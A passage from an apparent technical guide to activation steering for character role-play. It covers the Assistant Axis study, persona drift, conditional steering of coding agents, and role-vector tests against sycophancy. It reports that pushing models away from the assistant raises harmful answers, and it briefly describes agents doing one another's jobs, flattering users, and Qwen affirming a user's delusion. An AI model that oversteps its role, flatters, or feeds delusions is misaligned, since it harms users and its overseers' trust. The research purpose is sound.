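Herbster and colleagues tested two forms of intervention that correct a token only if its projection is below a boundary, but then move it past the boundary. One moves every such token to the same target. The other reflects the token across the boundary, so it moves by twice its distance from the boundary. With a boundary of 10 and a target of 20, the first method moves tokens at 4 and 9 to 20, while the second moves them to 16 and 11. Neither changes a token at 12. In the honesty test, the target method scored 77, fixed addition 75 and reflection 62. Small changes in layer or strength spoiled fixed addition, whereas the other two methods worked across a wider range of settings, which makes them useful when a fine-grained search isn't practical.

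The experimenter has to choose settings by scoring what the model writes, because the right projection doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In *ContextEcho* (2026), which studies how models' personas drift in long coding sessions, increasing the steering strength moved Qwen 3 32B's projection on the Assistant Axis steadily back towards the assistant, but a judge's score of the model's behaviour did not recover with it.

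### Sweeping layers and strengths

A sweep tries many combinations of layer and strength and scores the model's responses under each. It can use the questions held back during extraction, but the final test needs different questions, because the best combination's score in the sweep is partly due to luck and tends to be too high.

The usual rule is to choose the setting with the highest trait expression among those above a coherence floor. Herbster and colleagues set the floor at 90% of the unsteered model's coherence with a benign prompt. In the invented sweep below, an experimenter wants a model with 64 layers to play a sarcastic innkeeper. Each cell gives average trait expression, then average coherence, over 20 questions. Without steering, the scores are 6 and 95.

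| Layer (invented data) | Strength 0.1 of the norm | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 21 / 94 | 48 / 88 | 60 / 71 |
| 32 | 34 / 94 | 71 / 90 | 83 / 78 |
| 40 | 18 / 95 | 39 / 93 | 58 / 87 |

The coherence floor is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. Layer 32 at strength 0.3 produces the most sarcasm, but its coherence of 78 is below the floor. Of the remaining settings, layer 32 at strength 0.2 has the highest trait expression, at 71. The experimenter might next try strengths of 0.22 and 0.25 at layers 30 to 34, then fix the setting and run it once on the test questions. If trait expression drops to 65 on those questions, the experimenter should report 65.

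An average can hide a serious failure. If 19 responses have a coherence of 95 and one is gibberish with a score of 0, the average is still about 90. It helps to check the lowest scores too, and to read some responses from the chosen setting. The experimenter can also steer with random vectors of the same length, to check that the effect comes from the direction rather than from any disturbance of that size. Kelkar and colleagues did this while steering two models to agree less with their users. On Gemma, random vectors had little effect. On Qwen, they lowered the measure of agreement by 0.76 on average, and their effects varied so much that those of the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average.

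Kelkar and colleagues' sweep also shows what can happen when strength is chosen without requiring coherent output. For each vector, they picked the strength at which its effect differed most, in the expected direction, from that of random vectors. They flagged degraded output but didn't use the flag to choose the strength. For a "pacifist" role vector on Qwen, this method selected a strength of 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. They left that condition out of their main comparison.

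Raj searched in two stages, which requires testing fewer combinations. He first scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tried nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one, and chose the layer only by its effect on the behaviour. He then chose the strength with the largest effect among those whose estimated loss on three general benchmarks stayed within a limit. For the estimate, he used the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Finally, he tested the chosen setting on new questions without adjusting it further.

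Across four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, the 109 settings chosen this way raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and by 0.124 on new ones. The effects on capabilities were less predictable. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 40 of 55 settings passed both the behaviour test and the capability test on new data, but with a limit of 1 point only 9 of 24 did. Raj notes that sampling error may partly explain the low figure. His behaviour tests used two-way choices, and when he had the models write full answers for three of the behaviours, only flattery rose and fell with the steering as intended. An experimenter who wants a character to hold a conversation should therefore run the sweep on written responses, even though they take more work to generate and judge.

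Herbster and colleagues found that the earliest and latest layers responded poorly for every method, so a sweep can concentrate on the middle layers. They also found that they could reuse the same range of strengths for different traits, which narrows the search further.

### Steering only when needed

A fixed steering strength does not adjust for how well the model is already playing the role. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a prompt acts like steering with a different strength at each token. Conditional steering also varies the intervention, based on a measurement of the current activation. In the simplest version, the measurement only determines whether to steer. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this with a vector separating harmful from harmless prompts. Activation capping is also conditional, since it acts only on one side of a threshold.

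Yang and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, varies the strength continuously. They applied it to ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several copies of a model develop software together, each with a role such as chief executive, programmer or code reviewer. The agents sometimes do one another's jobs, as when a reviewer told only to comment on code rewrites it. With Qwen2.5 7B in ChatDev, at least one of the monitored agents did another's job in 42.67% of tasks.

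For each role that often overstepped, the researchers computed a vector and trained a detector. The vector is the average difference between the activations of a prompt's last token with and without the role's instructions. The detector is a linear classifier trained on activations from responses that kept to the role and responses that overstepped it. As the model writes each token, the detector estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping, and the system steers in proportion:

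h' = h + αpv

Yang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B at layer 18 with an α of 1.2, and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 22 with an α of 0.8. At the Qwen setting, the model receives 0.06v when p is 0.05 and 1.08v when p is 0.9. They built the vectors and detectors from one collection of programming tasks and tested them on 1,200 tasks from another. They also compared the method with a constant strength and with an on/off switch that steers whenever p exceeds 0.5. Quality in the table runs from 0 to 1 and averages three measures: whether the software is complete, whether it runs, and how closely it matches the request.

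| Method | Overstepping, ChatDev with Qwen | Quality | Overstepping, MetaGPT with Llama | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.67% of tasks | 0.755 | 25.33% of tasks | 0.685 |
| Constant strength | 5.92% | 0.821 | 6.75% | 0.742 |
| On/off switch | 9.83% | 0.822 | 10.50% | 0.751 |
| Strength scaled by p | 7.75% | 0.838 | 7.83% | 0.761 |

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping because it doesn't depend on a detector that sometimes misses a case, but it occasionally produced meaningless text from agents already keeping to their roles. Scaling by p gave the best software in both systems, though it beat constant steering by less than 0.02, and constant steering alone gave about three-quarters of the improvement in quality. GPT-4o judged which responses overstepped, and in a sample from ChatDev it agreed with manual labels 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the role.

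The agents in this study had professional roles that an assistant can perform without giving up its identity, and their prompts still contained the role's instructions. An experimenter who wants a non-assistant character could train a detector on responses that stay in character and responses that return to the assistant character. The detector would have to recognise the change early. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the estimated probability began to rise before the reviewer started rewriting the code, which left time to steer the reviewer back to commenting.

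## Moving a model off its assistant default

The vectors described so far point towards a trait or character that the experimenter has chosen. Experimenters can also find the direction that separates the assistant from other characters in general, and push the model away from the assistant along it. Lu and colleagues did this in the Assistant Axis study, released in January 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year. The study is the main evidence on what a tuned model turns into when it stops being the assistant.

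### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role, and the researchers chose 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role from each model. To record the default assistant, the researchers asked the same questions with no system prompt and with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself".

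A model judge sorted the responses into full, partial and no role-play. If at least ten of a role's responses were full role-play, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations from those responses into a role vector. They did the same separately for partial role-play. The robot role could therefore yield two vectors, one from responses in which the model answered as a robot and one from responses in which it answered as an AI with robotic habits. Out of a possible 550 vectors per model, Llama yielded 377, Gemma 448 and Qwen 463.

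The researchers then used principal-component analysis to find the main ways these vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Suppose three characters lie at (−6, 1), (0, −2) and (6, 1). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 72, the squares of the second add up to 6, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The first component is therefore the horizontal direction, which accounts for 72/78, or 92%, of the variance.

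Four components account for 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, compared with 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. The vectors have thousands of entries, so relatively few dimensions capture most of the difference between characters. But in ordinary chat responses, the components of this persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

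The first component is nearly the same in all three models. It runs from roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan, and the roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 for every pair of models. The later components differ more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective minds such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. Lu and colleagues named these components from the lists of roles at each end and didn't test the names by steering.

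When each of the first ten components is scaled so that the two most extreme roles lie at 0 and 1, the default assistant is 0.03 from the nearer edge on the first component. On the other nine, it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge, where 0.50 is the exact middle. The assistant is thus extreme only on the first component. A model that moves away from it can go in only one direction along that component, but could end up almost anywhere along the others.

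### The Assistant Axis

The first component is computed from the roles alone and was not designed to find the assistant, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly. At each layer, the axis is a difference of means, the default assistant's mean activation minus the average of all the role vectors from full role-play. Adding the axis moves the model towards the assistant, and subtracting it moves the model away. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. Steering with either had similar effects, but they recommend the difference of means for other models. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release, the default assistant was not at either end of the first component.

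The axis could depend on which roles people chose to include in that average. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* provides some evidence that this dependence is weak. An English axis for Qwen built from 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Even a version that used the persona-vector procedure to contrast the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis reached 0.831. Experimenters can therefore start with a fraction of the original data when building the axis for a new model.

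### What replaces the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested steering on 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually took on these roles while still calling themselves an AI, so steering could change how they identified themselves. The test used four system prompts for each role and five questions: who the model was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model, and whether it was role-playing. This gave 1,000 combinations of role, prompt and question at each steering strength. A judge sorted the answers by speaker. The main categories were the assistant, a human, a nonhuman character with a name like "AccountBot", and a mystical voice.

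All three models took on new identities more often as steering pushed them away from the assistant, but the identities differed:

| Model | Identities that steering brought out | An answer without steering | The answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly humans with invented lives | A mentor created by researchers at Alibaba Cloud | A mentor born in a small town in Alabama |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman characters | "Judge LawBot", an AI emulating a judge | "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft" |
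| Llama 3.3 70B | Humans and nonhuman characters about equally | A strategic planner named Ethan Thompson | A planner named Ka'zion, after a pause to consult the cosmos |

Under strong steering, Gemma and Llama both shifted to a theatrical speaker with mystical, poetic prose. Qwen kept portraying humans for longer, including the debugger Alex Carter and the economist from São Paulo, but it changed in the same way when steered further. The debugger became a coder called C-17 who said "I pray to the god of the code". The economist stopped mentioning São Paulo and urged the user to go out and find the answer, calling this the only way to be free.

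Llama was the most likely of the three models to take on a new identity and needed steering the least. Given a role, it often adopted a human persona without any steering, and it admitted to role-playing if asked directly. Strong steering replaced these ordinary characters with mystical ones. For the role of planner, the unsteered persona, Ethan Thompson, was more believable than the strongly steered one, Ka'zion.

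The judge's instructions also affect the split between human and nonhuman characters. The judge counted an answer as nonhuman if the model spoke as the role, never mentioned being an AI and didn't clearly pretend to be human. That category may therefore include both named bots and characters that are just vague.

The mystical voice makes sense given how the axis is built. Suppose the assistant has a projection of 10 on the axis, a debugger 8, the average character 4 and a bard 0. Subtracting 4 from the debugger's projection makes it typical of characters in general. Subtracting 8 takes it past the average to the level of bards and ghosts, while the rest of the activation still concerns debugging, so one would expect something roughly like a coder who prays to a god of code. At Qwen's middle layer, a step of less than a fifth of a typical activation's length would cover the distance from the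 assistant to the average character. The English axis in the language study has a length of about 23 at that layer, and typical activations of whole responses are 123 to 184 long, depending on the language.

The same study used a tool that estimates which words a direction makes a model more disposed to write. At the assistant end, the words included "recommendations" and "assistance". At the other end, a Chinese word for "eternal" ranked high in 27 of the 31 languages, and words for "forever" and "ancient" appeared in fewer. (A German word for "erotic" ranked high in 28, which is harder to connect with anything the steered models wrote.)

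Strong steering is a poor way to get a wide range of characters. Lu and colleagues published five samples from Llama under strong steering, with a researcher, a planner, a moderator, an engineer and an economist. The first four all include a tapestry and a symphony, whereas the answers to the same prompts without steering at least sounded different from one another. The milder human characters may be repetitive too, since two of Qwen's have the surname Carter, and both Qwen and Gemma produced an Evelyn. These samples were selected, so they can't show how common the repetition is. The role test didn't measure it either, because it counted how often a model left the assistant character, not how many distinct characters it reached.

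Steering away from the assistant therefore weakens the default character without fully determining what replaces it. The prompt still supplies the occupation, but whether the speaker is human, where it was born and how it talks depend partly on the model, which is presumably why Qwen and Gemma answered the same prompts so differently. The choice of direction also has some influence. When the researchers steered Qwen along the first component instead of the Assistant Axis, it invented human experiences more often and was mystical less often. An experimenter who needs a particular character should describe it in detail in the prompt, or add a vector for it, and steer only slightly away from the assistant.

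### Drift during a conversation

A conversation can also move a model along the axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations, up to 15 turns long, in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions of AI. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The three tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted when users asked for particular creative voices. All three tested models drifted well away from the assistant in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

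Each response's position on the axis depended most on the latest user message. The researchers could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in that position from a numerical representation of the message alone, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the response moved from the one before. The next message can therefore bring back a model that has drifted. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant, while emotional disclosures, requests to write in a specific voice, and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away.

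In one case study, a user prompted Qwen to play a dishonest information broker. Asking about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the assistant character, while asking for explanations moved it back. Qwen had complied with earlier harmful requests in every run, but after enough explanations it refused the next one in half of the runs.

The same pattern would matter to someone running a harmless character. Asking the innkeeper about his childhood helps keep the model in character, while asking him how to make the stew probably pulls it back towards the assistant. A fixed steering strength that suits the first question may be too weak for the second. The evidence for this pattern comes from conversations with simulated users, which Lu and colleagues inspected for naturalness. They suggest repeating the experiment with people.

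### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Much of a model's caution is also tied to the assistant character, so moving the model away from it can make harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to create 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer. The rate tended to rise with the first response's distance from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

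Squaring those correlations shows that distance accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation in harm, so most of the variation depends on something else. The role itself is an obvious candidate, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. It seems that distance makes bad behaviour possible and the character determines whether it happens. A model playing a kindly innkeeper need not be dangerous, but the experimenter can no longer count on it to refuse as the assistant would, and has to test whether it does.

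Steering a model along the axis shows that the link is at least partly causal. When users set up harmful characters to get harmful answers, the unsteered models gave such answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when users asked the questions without the character. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate considerably, usually because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusing. Steering away increased the rate slightly, until the output degraded.

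Activation capping instead keeps a model near its default by setting a floor on the projection onto the axis. With the best settings, it reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers also replayed conversations in which users had become isolated or delusional. In one, a user believed they were awakening the model, and Qwen's uncapped reply called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, the reply was hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

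Capping didn't stop Qwen from playing the information broker, but the capped model offered ethical alternatives or refused. A model can apparently play a part to some extent without moving far from the assistant, and that may be enough for a customer-service simulation or a children's game. It's unclear how convincing such a character is, because the capping tests measured harm and general ability, not how well the model played a part.

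### Does steering recover something older than tuning?

If developers create the assistant by selecting one character from a base model's repertoire, steering away from it might bring back the others. One way to test this is to steer a base model, which has never been trained as an assistant, along the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions about themselves, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength.

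Steering towards the assistant made the base models more likely to describe helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and to call themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell sharply in both models. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that later training added the idea of being an AI.

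The decline in spiritual speakers also suggests where the mystical voice comes from. If the base model already places consultants and preachers at opposite ends of this direction, then steering a tuned model hard away from the assistant would produce something like a preacher, and the voice would come from its pretraining text. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it steered towards the assistant and so shows more about the assistant's origins than about what lies in the other direction.

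Vectors for individual traits have been found much earlier in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026) uses OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. The researchers extracted vectors for malice, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 points in pretraining, the long first phase that produces a base model. They found usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors may have formed even earlier, but the extraction procedure needs coherent text, which earlier snapshots couldn't write.

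Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished chat model, which had since gone through the rest of pretraining and three stages of tuning. The cosine similarity between a snapshot's vector and the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining started at only about 0.3 and rose steadily. Vectors from later snapshots tended to have stronger effects on the chat model. Pretraining seems to refine the directions gradually, and tuning preserves them.

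Tuning did change how strongly the model responded to the vectors. The first stage, in which OLMo learned from sample dialogues, weakened only its response to the rudeness vector. Its response to the malice and flattery vectors dropped at the second stage, which trained the model to prefer some replies to others. The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little difference. A trait that is hard to bring out in a chat model may therefore have been suppressed rather than erased.

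The results varied by trait and model. Humour barely emerged in OLMo even by the end of pretraining, so some traits that matter for fictional characters may form late or weakly. In a second model, Apertus 8B, vectors for malice had almost no effect on the chat version unless they were extracted after the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens of text. But humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo.

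The study followed single traits, so it leaves open whether a whole character, such as an innkeeper, has an equally early direction. Steering also does not turn a tuned model back into a base model. When asked its name, a steered Qwen playing a secretary gave a human name and then added "How may I assist you this day?" Qwen as an accountant ended by asking what the user wanted to untangle, and a steered Gemma invited the user to ask it anything. The models took on new identities but kept much of the assistant's eagerness to help, which fits the view that tuning shapes more than a single direction can undo.

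### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues extracted the assistant axis in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* repeats their extraction for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using machine translations of the prompts and questions. The axes' cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. The axes would all be nearly parallel if every language shared a single representation of the assistant.

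Random variation in the extraction doesn't explain the gap. Two separate English runs agreed at 0.969, and two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, far above Swahili's similarity to English. What predicted the similarity was how much text in the language exists online, which the researchers estimated from its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages:

| Languages by share of web pages | Mean cosine with the English axis | Responses that were full role-play |
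|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 0.846 | 82.4% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | 0.577 | 37.9% |

The last column matters most to readers who want a model to play characters. With equivalent prompts, Qwen fully played its role less than half as often in the rarest languages as in the most common ones. The axes for rare languages were also shorter, which means the assistant and the role-played characters were closer together. Both were less distinct in those languages. Part of the difference could come from the judge or from translation errors, since no native speakers checked either.

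Chinese is an exception, because it is common online but its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest, so the assistant was unusually far from the characters it played in Chinese. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and the study suggests the assistant may have learned something in Chinese that it didn't learn in English, such as stricter rule-following on political topics.

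The differences between axes mattered less for steering than the cosines might suggest. In nine languages, the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant while it played a character designed to give harmful help. An axis from the language itself raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did, a small but statistically clear difference. An English axis is therefore a workable starting point, though one extracted in the character's own language should do slightly better. The study didn't repeat the identity questions, so we don't know whether a Swahili debugger would call itself Juma or Qwen. The link with online text also held for Gemma and, more weakly, for Llama, but the steering test covered only Qwen.

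### Ready-made role vectors

Lu and colleagues also released their role vectors, so other people can steer towards a skeptic or a judge without extracting the vectors themselves. Kelkar and colleagues tested how well this reduces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. They compared vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a purpose-built vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each role vector was the difference between the role and the default assistant, so it also steered the model away from the assistant.

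The test consisted of 300 philosophical questions, each with two possible answers, one of which matched an opinion the user had just stated. The main measure was the logarithm of the ratio of the agreeing answer's probability to the other's. It averaged 1.01 for unsteered Gemma, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of agreeing, and 3.00 for unsteered Qwen, or about 20 to 1. The table shows how much each vector changed this measure.

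| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Assistant Axis | −0.38 | −2.41 |
| Random, mean of ten | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing, because the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors. On Qwen, steering in almost any direction reduced agreement. The Assistant Axis did better than every role, and steering away from the Contrarian role had exactly the same effect as steering towards Devil's Advocate. The measure also overstates some vectors' effects. The Judge vector nearly matched the targeted vector in the table, but it reduced the share of questions on which Qwen chose the agreeing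 answer by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted vector.

Qwen may have responded to everything because the steps were large enough to disturb the model whatever their direction. Kelkar and colleagues used a step of 200 on Qwen. According to the language study, the assistant and the average character are about 23 apart at the same layer, so the step was nearly nine times that distance.

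A role's name was a poor guide to what its vector did. Kelkar and colleagues expected conformist roles, such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator, to make the models more agreeable. On Gemma the effects were close to zero, and on Qwen the tests were inconclusive, partly because the model already agreed 84% of the time. Steering towards Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it. In Gemma, the vector for Judge, another critical role, was more similar to Peacekeeper's than to Scientist's or Contrarian's. Anyone using a vector from the library should therefore test it in both directions on the model they plan to steer before relying on its label.

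Two of the critical roles, Skeptic and Judge, left factual answers intact in a small test. On 16 true and false claims, Qwen gave the correct fact every time with either vector, as it did without steering. With Devil's Advocate it gave the correct fact on 13, and the grader couldn't decide on the other three. The grader was a single AI model that wasn't blinded to the vector in use. A role vector may also give a model the role's manner while leaving it speaking as the assistant. When a user claimed that water is a chemical element, Qwen, steered with the Skeptic vector, began its answer, "As an AI assistant, I must respectfully disagree".

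## Which traits and characters a direction can express

The extraction procedure returns a vector for almost any description, whether of a mood, a job or a famous scientist. Some of these vectors change the model's writing as intended, while others have little effect or mostly damage the writing. Two surveys, one of 50 behaviours and one of 53 traits, give the broadest picture of which descriptions produce effective vectors.

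### Steering and prompting across 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, covering personality traits (such as extraversion), undesirable behaviours (such as flattery), archetypes (such as a pirate or a vegan), public figures (such as Marie Curie) and formatting habits (such as double spacing). They extracted the vectors at layer 15 with a version of the persona-vector procedure, using 20 questions per behaviour. They compared the results with those of a plain prompt that began "You are" and described the target. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the responses showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

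| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Undesirable behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Results sometimes varied widely within a category. Steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting for making up facts, so it probably scored lower than prompting for other undesirable behaviours. For Marie Curie and the doctor, steering scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting. Among the formatting habits, steering produced double spacing but often failed to produce capital letters.

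Trait expression rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance (how well a response addresses the question) declined from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. More contrast data let the model tolerate stronger steering. Bas and Novak suggest that about ten examples are enough to find a direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise in it, though they plot this only for the vegan. The separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict success. Its correlation with the steered trait score was −0.045 across the 50 behaviours, so a well-separated contrast set can still yield a poor vector.

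Across all trials, steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with around 80 and 88 for prompted responses. The steered averages probably overstate the damage at a sensible strength, because the trials covered strengths from 1 to 20. For example, coherence would average 49.3 if half the trials were as coherent as prompting and the other half scored about 11. In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered the same model with vectors from a similar procedure. Strengths between 1 and 2.5 worked well, but performance had declined by a strength of 5. If the units are comparable, most of Bas and Novak's range was too strong to be useful.

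The trait scores in the table are also hard to interpret because Bas and Novak don't state which steering strengths they come from. They report that, as steering strength increases, personality traits reach lower peaks than archetypes and decline sooner. Yet archetypes average almost 24 points below personality traits in the table. If this description of the curves is right, a pirate vector at its best strength may come much closer to prompting than 67.1 suggests.

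The choice of layer could matter as much. Pai and colleagues tested layers 12 to 24 and found layer 20 close to the best in all three of their models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In *PERSONA*, a vector for carelessness in Qwen2.5 7B gave a trait score of 15.6 at layer 15 and 84.4 at layer 20. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't express the target. Bas and Novak acknowledge this, and that a larger model might respond differently.

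The high score for personality traits also calls for some caution, because the comparison doesn't include an unsteered model. In *PERSONA*, unsteered Qwen2.5 7B already scored 93.5 for dependability and 90.8 for compassion. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from the assistant's usual manner rather than from steering.

Averages can also hide failures on individual questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of every vector it tested varied widely between inputs, and that on some inputs the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. An average of 67 for a pirate could come from a model that sounds convincingly like a pirate in most answers and not at all like one in the rest.

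### Disposition and knowledge

Bas and Novak explain the gap between categories by proposing that steering changes dispositions but doesn't supply knowledge. In their view, a vector can make the model more anxious or more flattering, but it can't make the model bring up the fact that Marie Curie discovered radium if nothing in the context does. In January 2026 they renamed the paper *What Can We Actually Steer?*, dropping the phrase "Not Learned Facts".

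Facts may be hard to steer because a difference of means keeps what the positive examples have in common. If radium matters to only two of the 20 questions, it contributes a tenth as much to the mean as it would if it mattered to all of them, whereas a formal tone present in every example is kept in full. A prompt, by contrast, keeps the name "Marie Curie" in the context, so the model can retrieve whichever fact is relevant to the current question.

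The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The judge scored how well a response matched the target overall, so Marie Curie's low score could equally reflect lost coherence or an unsuitable layer. A better test would be to ask the steered model about her life and check the answers, then repeat the questions with a short biography in the prompt. If missing knowledge is the problem, the biography should close most of the gap.

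The distinction between disposition and knowledge also doesn't fully explain the results. A stage pirate needs little more than a stock vocabulary, while a doctor needs a lot of medical knowledge. But the unsteered model already uses that knowledge when a user asks about a rash, and the doctor was still among the largest losses.

Vectors can change what a model says as well as how it says it. Pai and colleagues asked a steered model to redesign a hospital. With an environmentalist vector, it proposed community gardens to encourage exercise and reduce stress, while a creative-professional vector mostly changed the wording. Golden Gate Claude kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, though Anthropic didn't steer it with a difference of means. Both examples go beyond a change in disposition, but neither shows a model accurately recalling a biography.

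Some of the weakness may come from using the difference of means rather than from steering in general. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents another way to extract a single direction. The tuned version beat every other steering method in all 12 settings, which included topical and factual targets. One benchmark, AxBench, scores responses on whether they express a given concept while staying fluent and following the instruction. The new method improved on the difference of means by 75% to 151% on this benchmark, but prompting the model with the concept in words still scored highest.

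Missing facts may matter little for a fictional character, because there is no biography to check the innkeeper's account of his childhood against. Lu and colleagues' steered models readily invented names and home towns. When a character depends on particular facts, the experimenter can put them in the prompt and use the vector to set the character's manner.

### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

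Zeng and colleagues measured how far steering raises a trait above the level the model already shows, which is the comparison missing from Bas and Novak's table. For each of the 53 traits in their July 2026 audit of Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, they averaged the judge's scores over several layers, first without steering and then at their maximum strength of 2.5, and assigned a label:

| Label | Unsteered score | Gain from steering |
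|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 points |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 points, with scores tending to rise with strength at one or more layers |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10 points, or no usable contrast data |

The two models had similar results on three of the four groups of traits but differed on general traits, which include sarcasm, optimism and the Big Five personality traits. Each cell in the next table gives the numbers of steerable, natural and intractable traits.

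| Group | Traits | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary-school teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Task-related | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The few intractable traits were mostly failings in a clinician or close to harmful behaviour. The total for gpt-oss-20b is one short because one general trait yielded no vector.

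Most of the natural traits are virtues in an assistant, such as patience and empathy. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who hadn't seen the results to say which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, including all six that were natural in both models, and none of the other ten was natural. This is one expert's view, but it fits the idea that training has already instilled the traits developers want and that steering mainly adds departures from them. An experimenter who wants to simulate a kind, attentive therapist probably doesn't need a vector. A vector is more useful for simulating a therapist who reassures patients too quickly, as an example for trainees to criticise.

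Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or unwelcome styles. The five biggest gains in Qwen3 8B were for hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, making up facts and over-identifying with a patient. In gpt-oss-20b they were for hyperbole, playful creativity, excessive validation, flattery and over-interpretation. Some of this is due to the 100-point scale, because a trait that starts at 5 can gain 95 points while one that starts at 65 can gain only 35. The judge may also give caricatured responses higher scores here, as it can during extraction.

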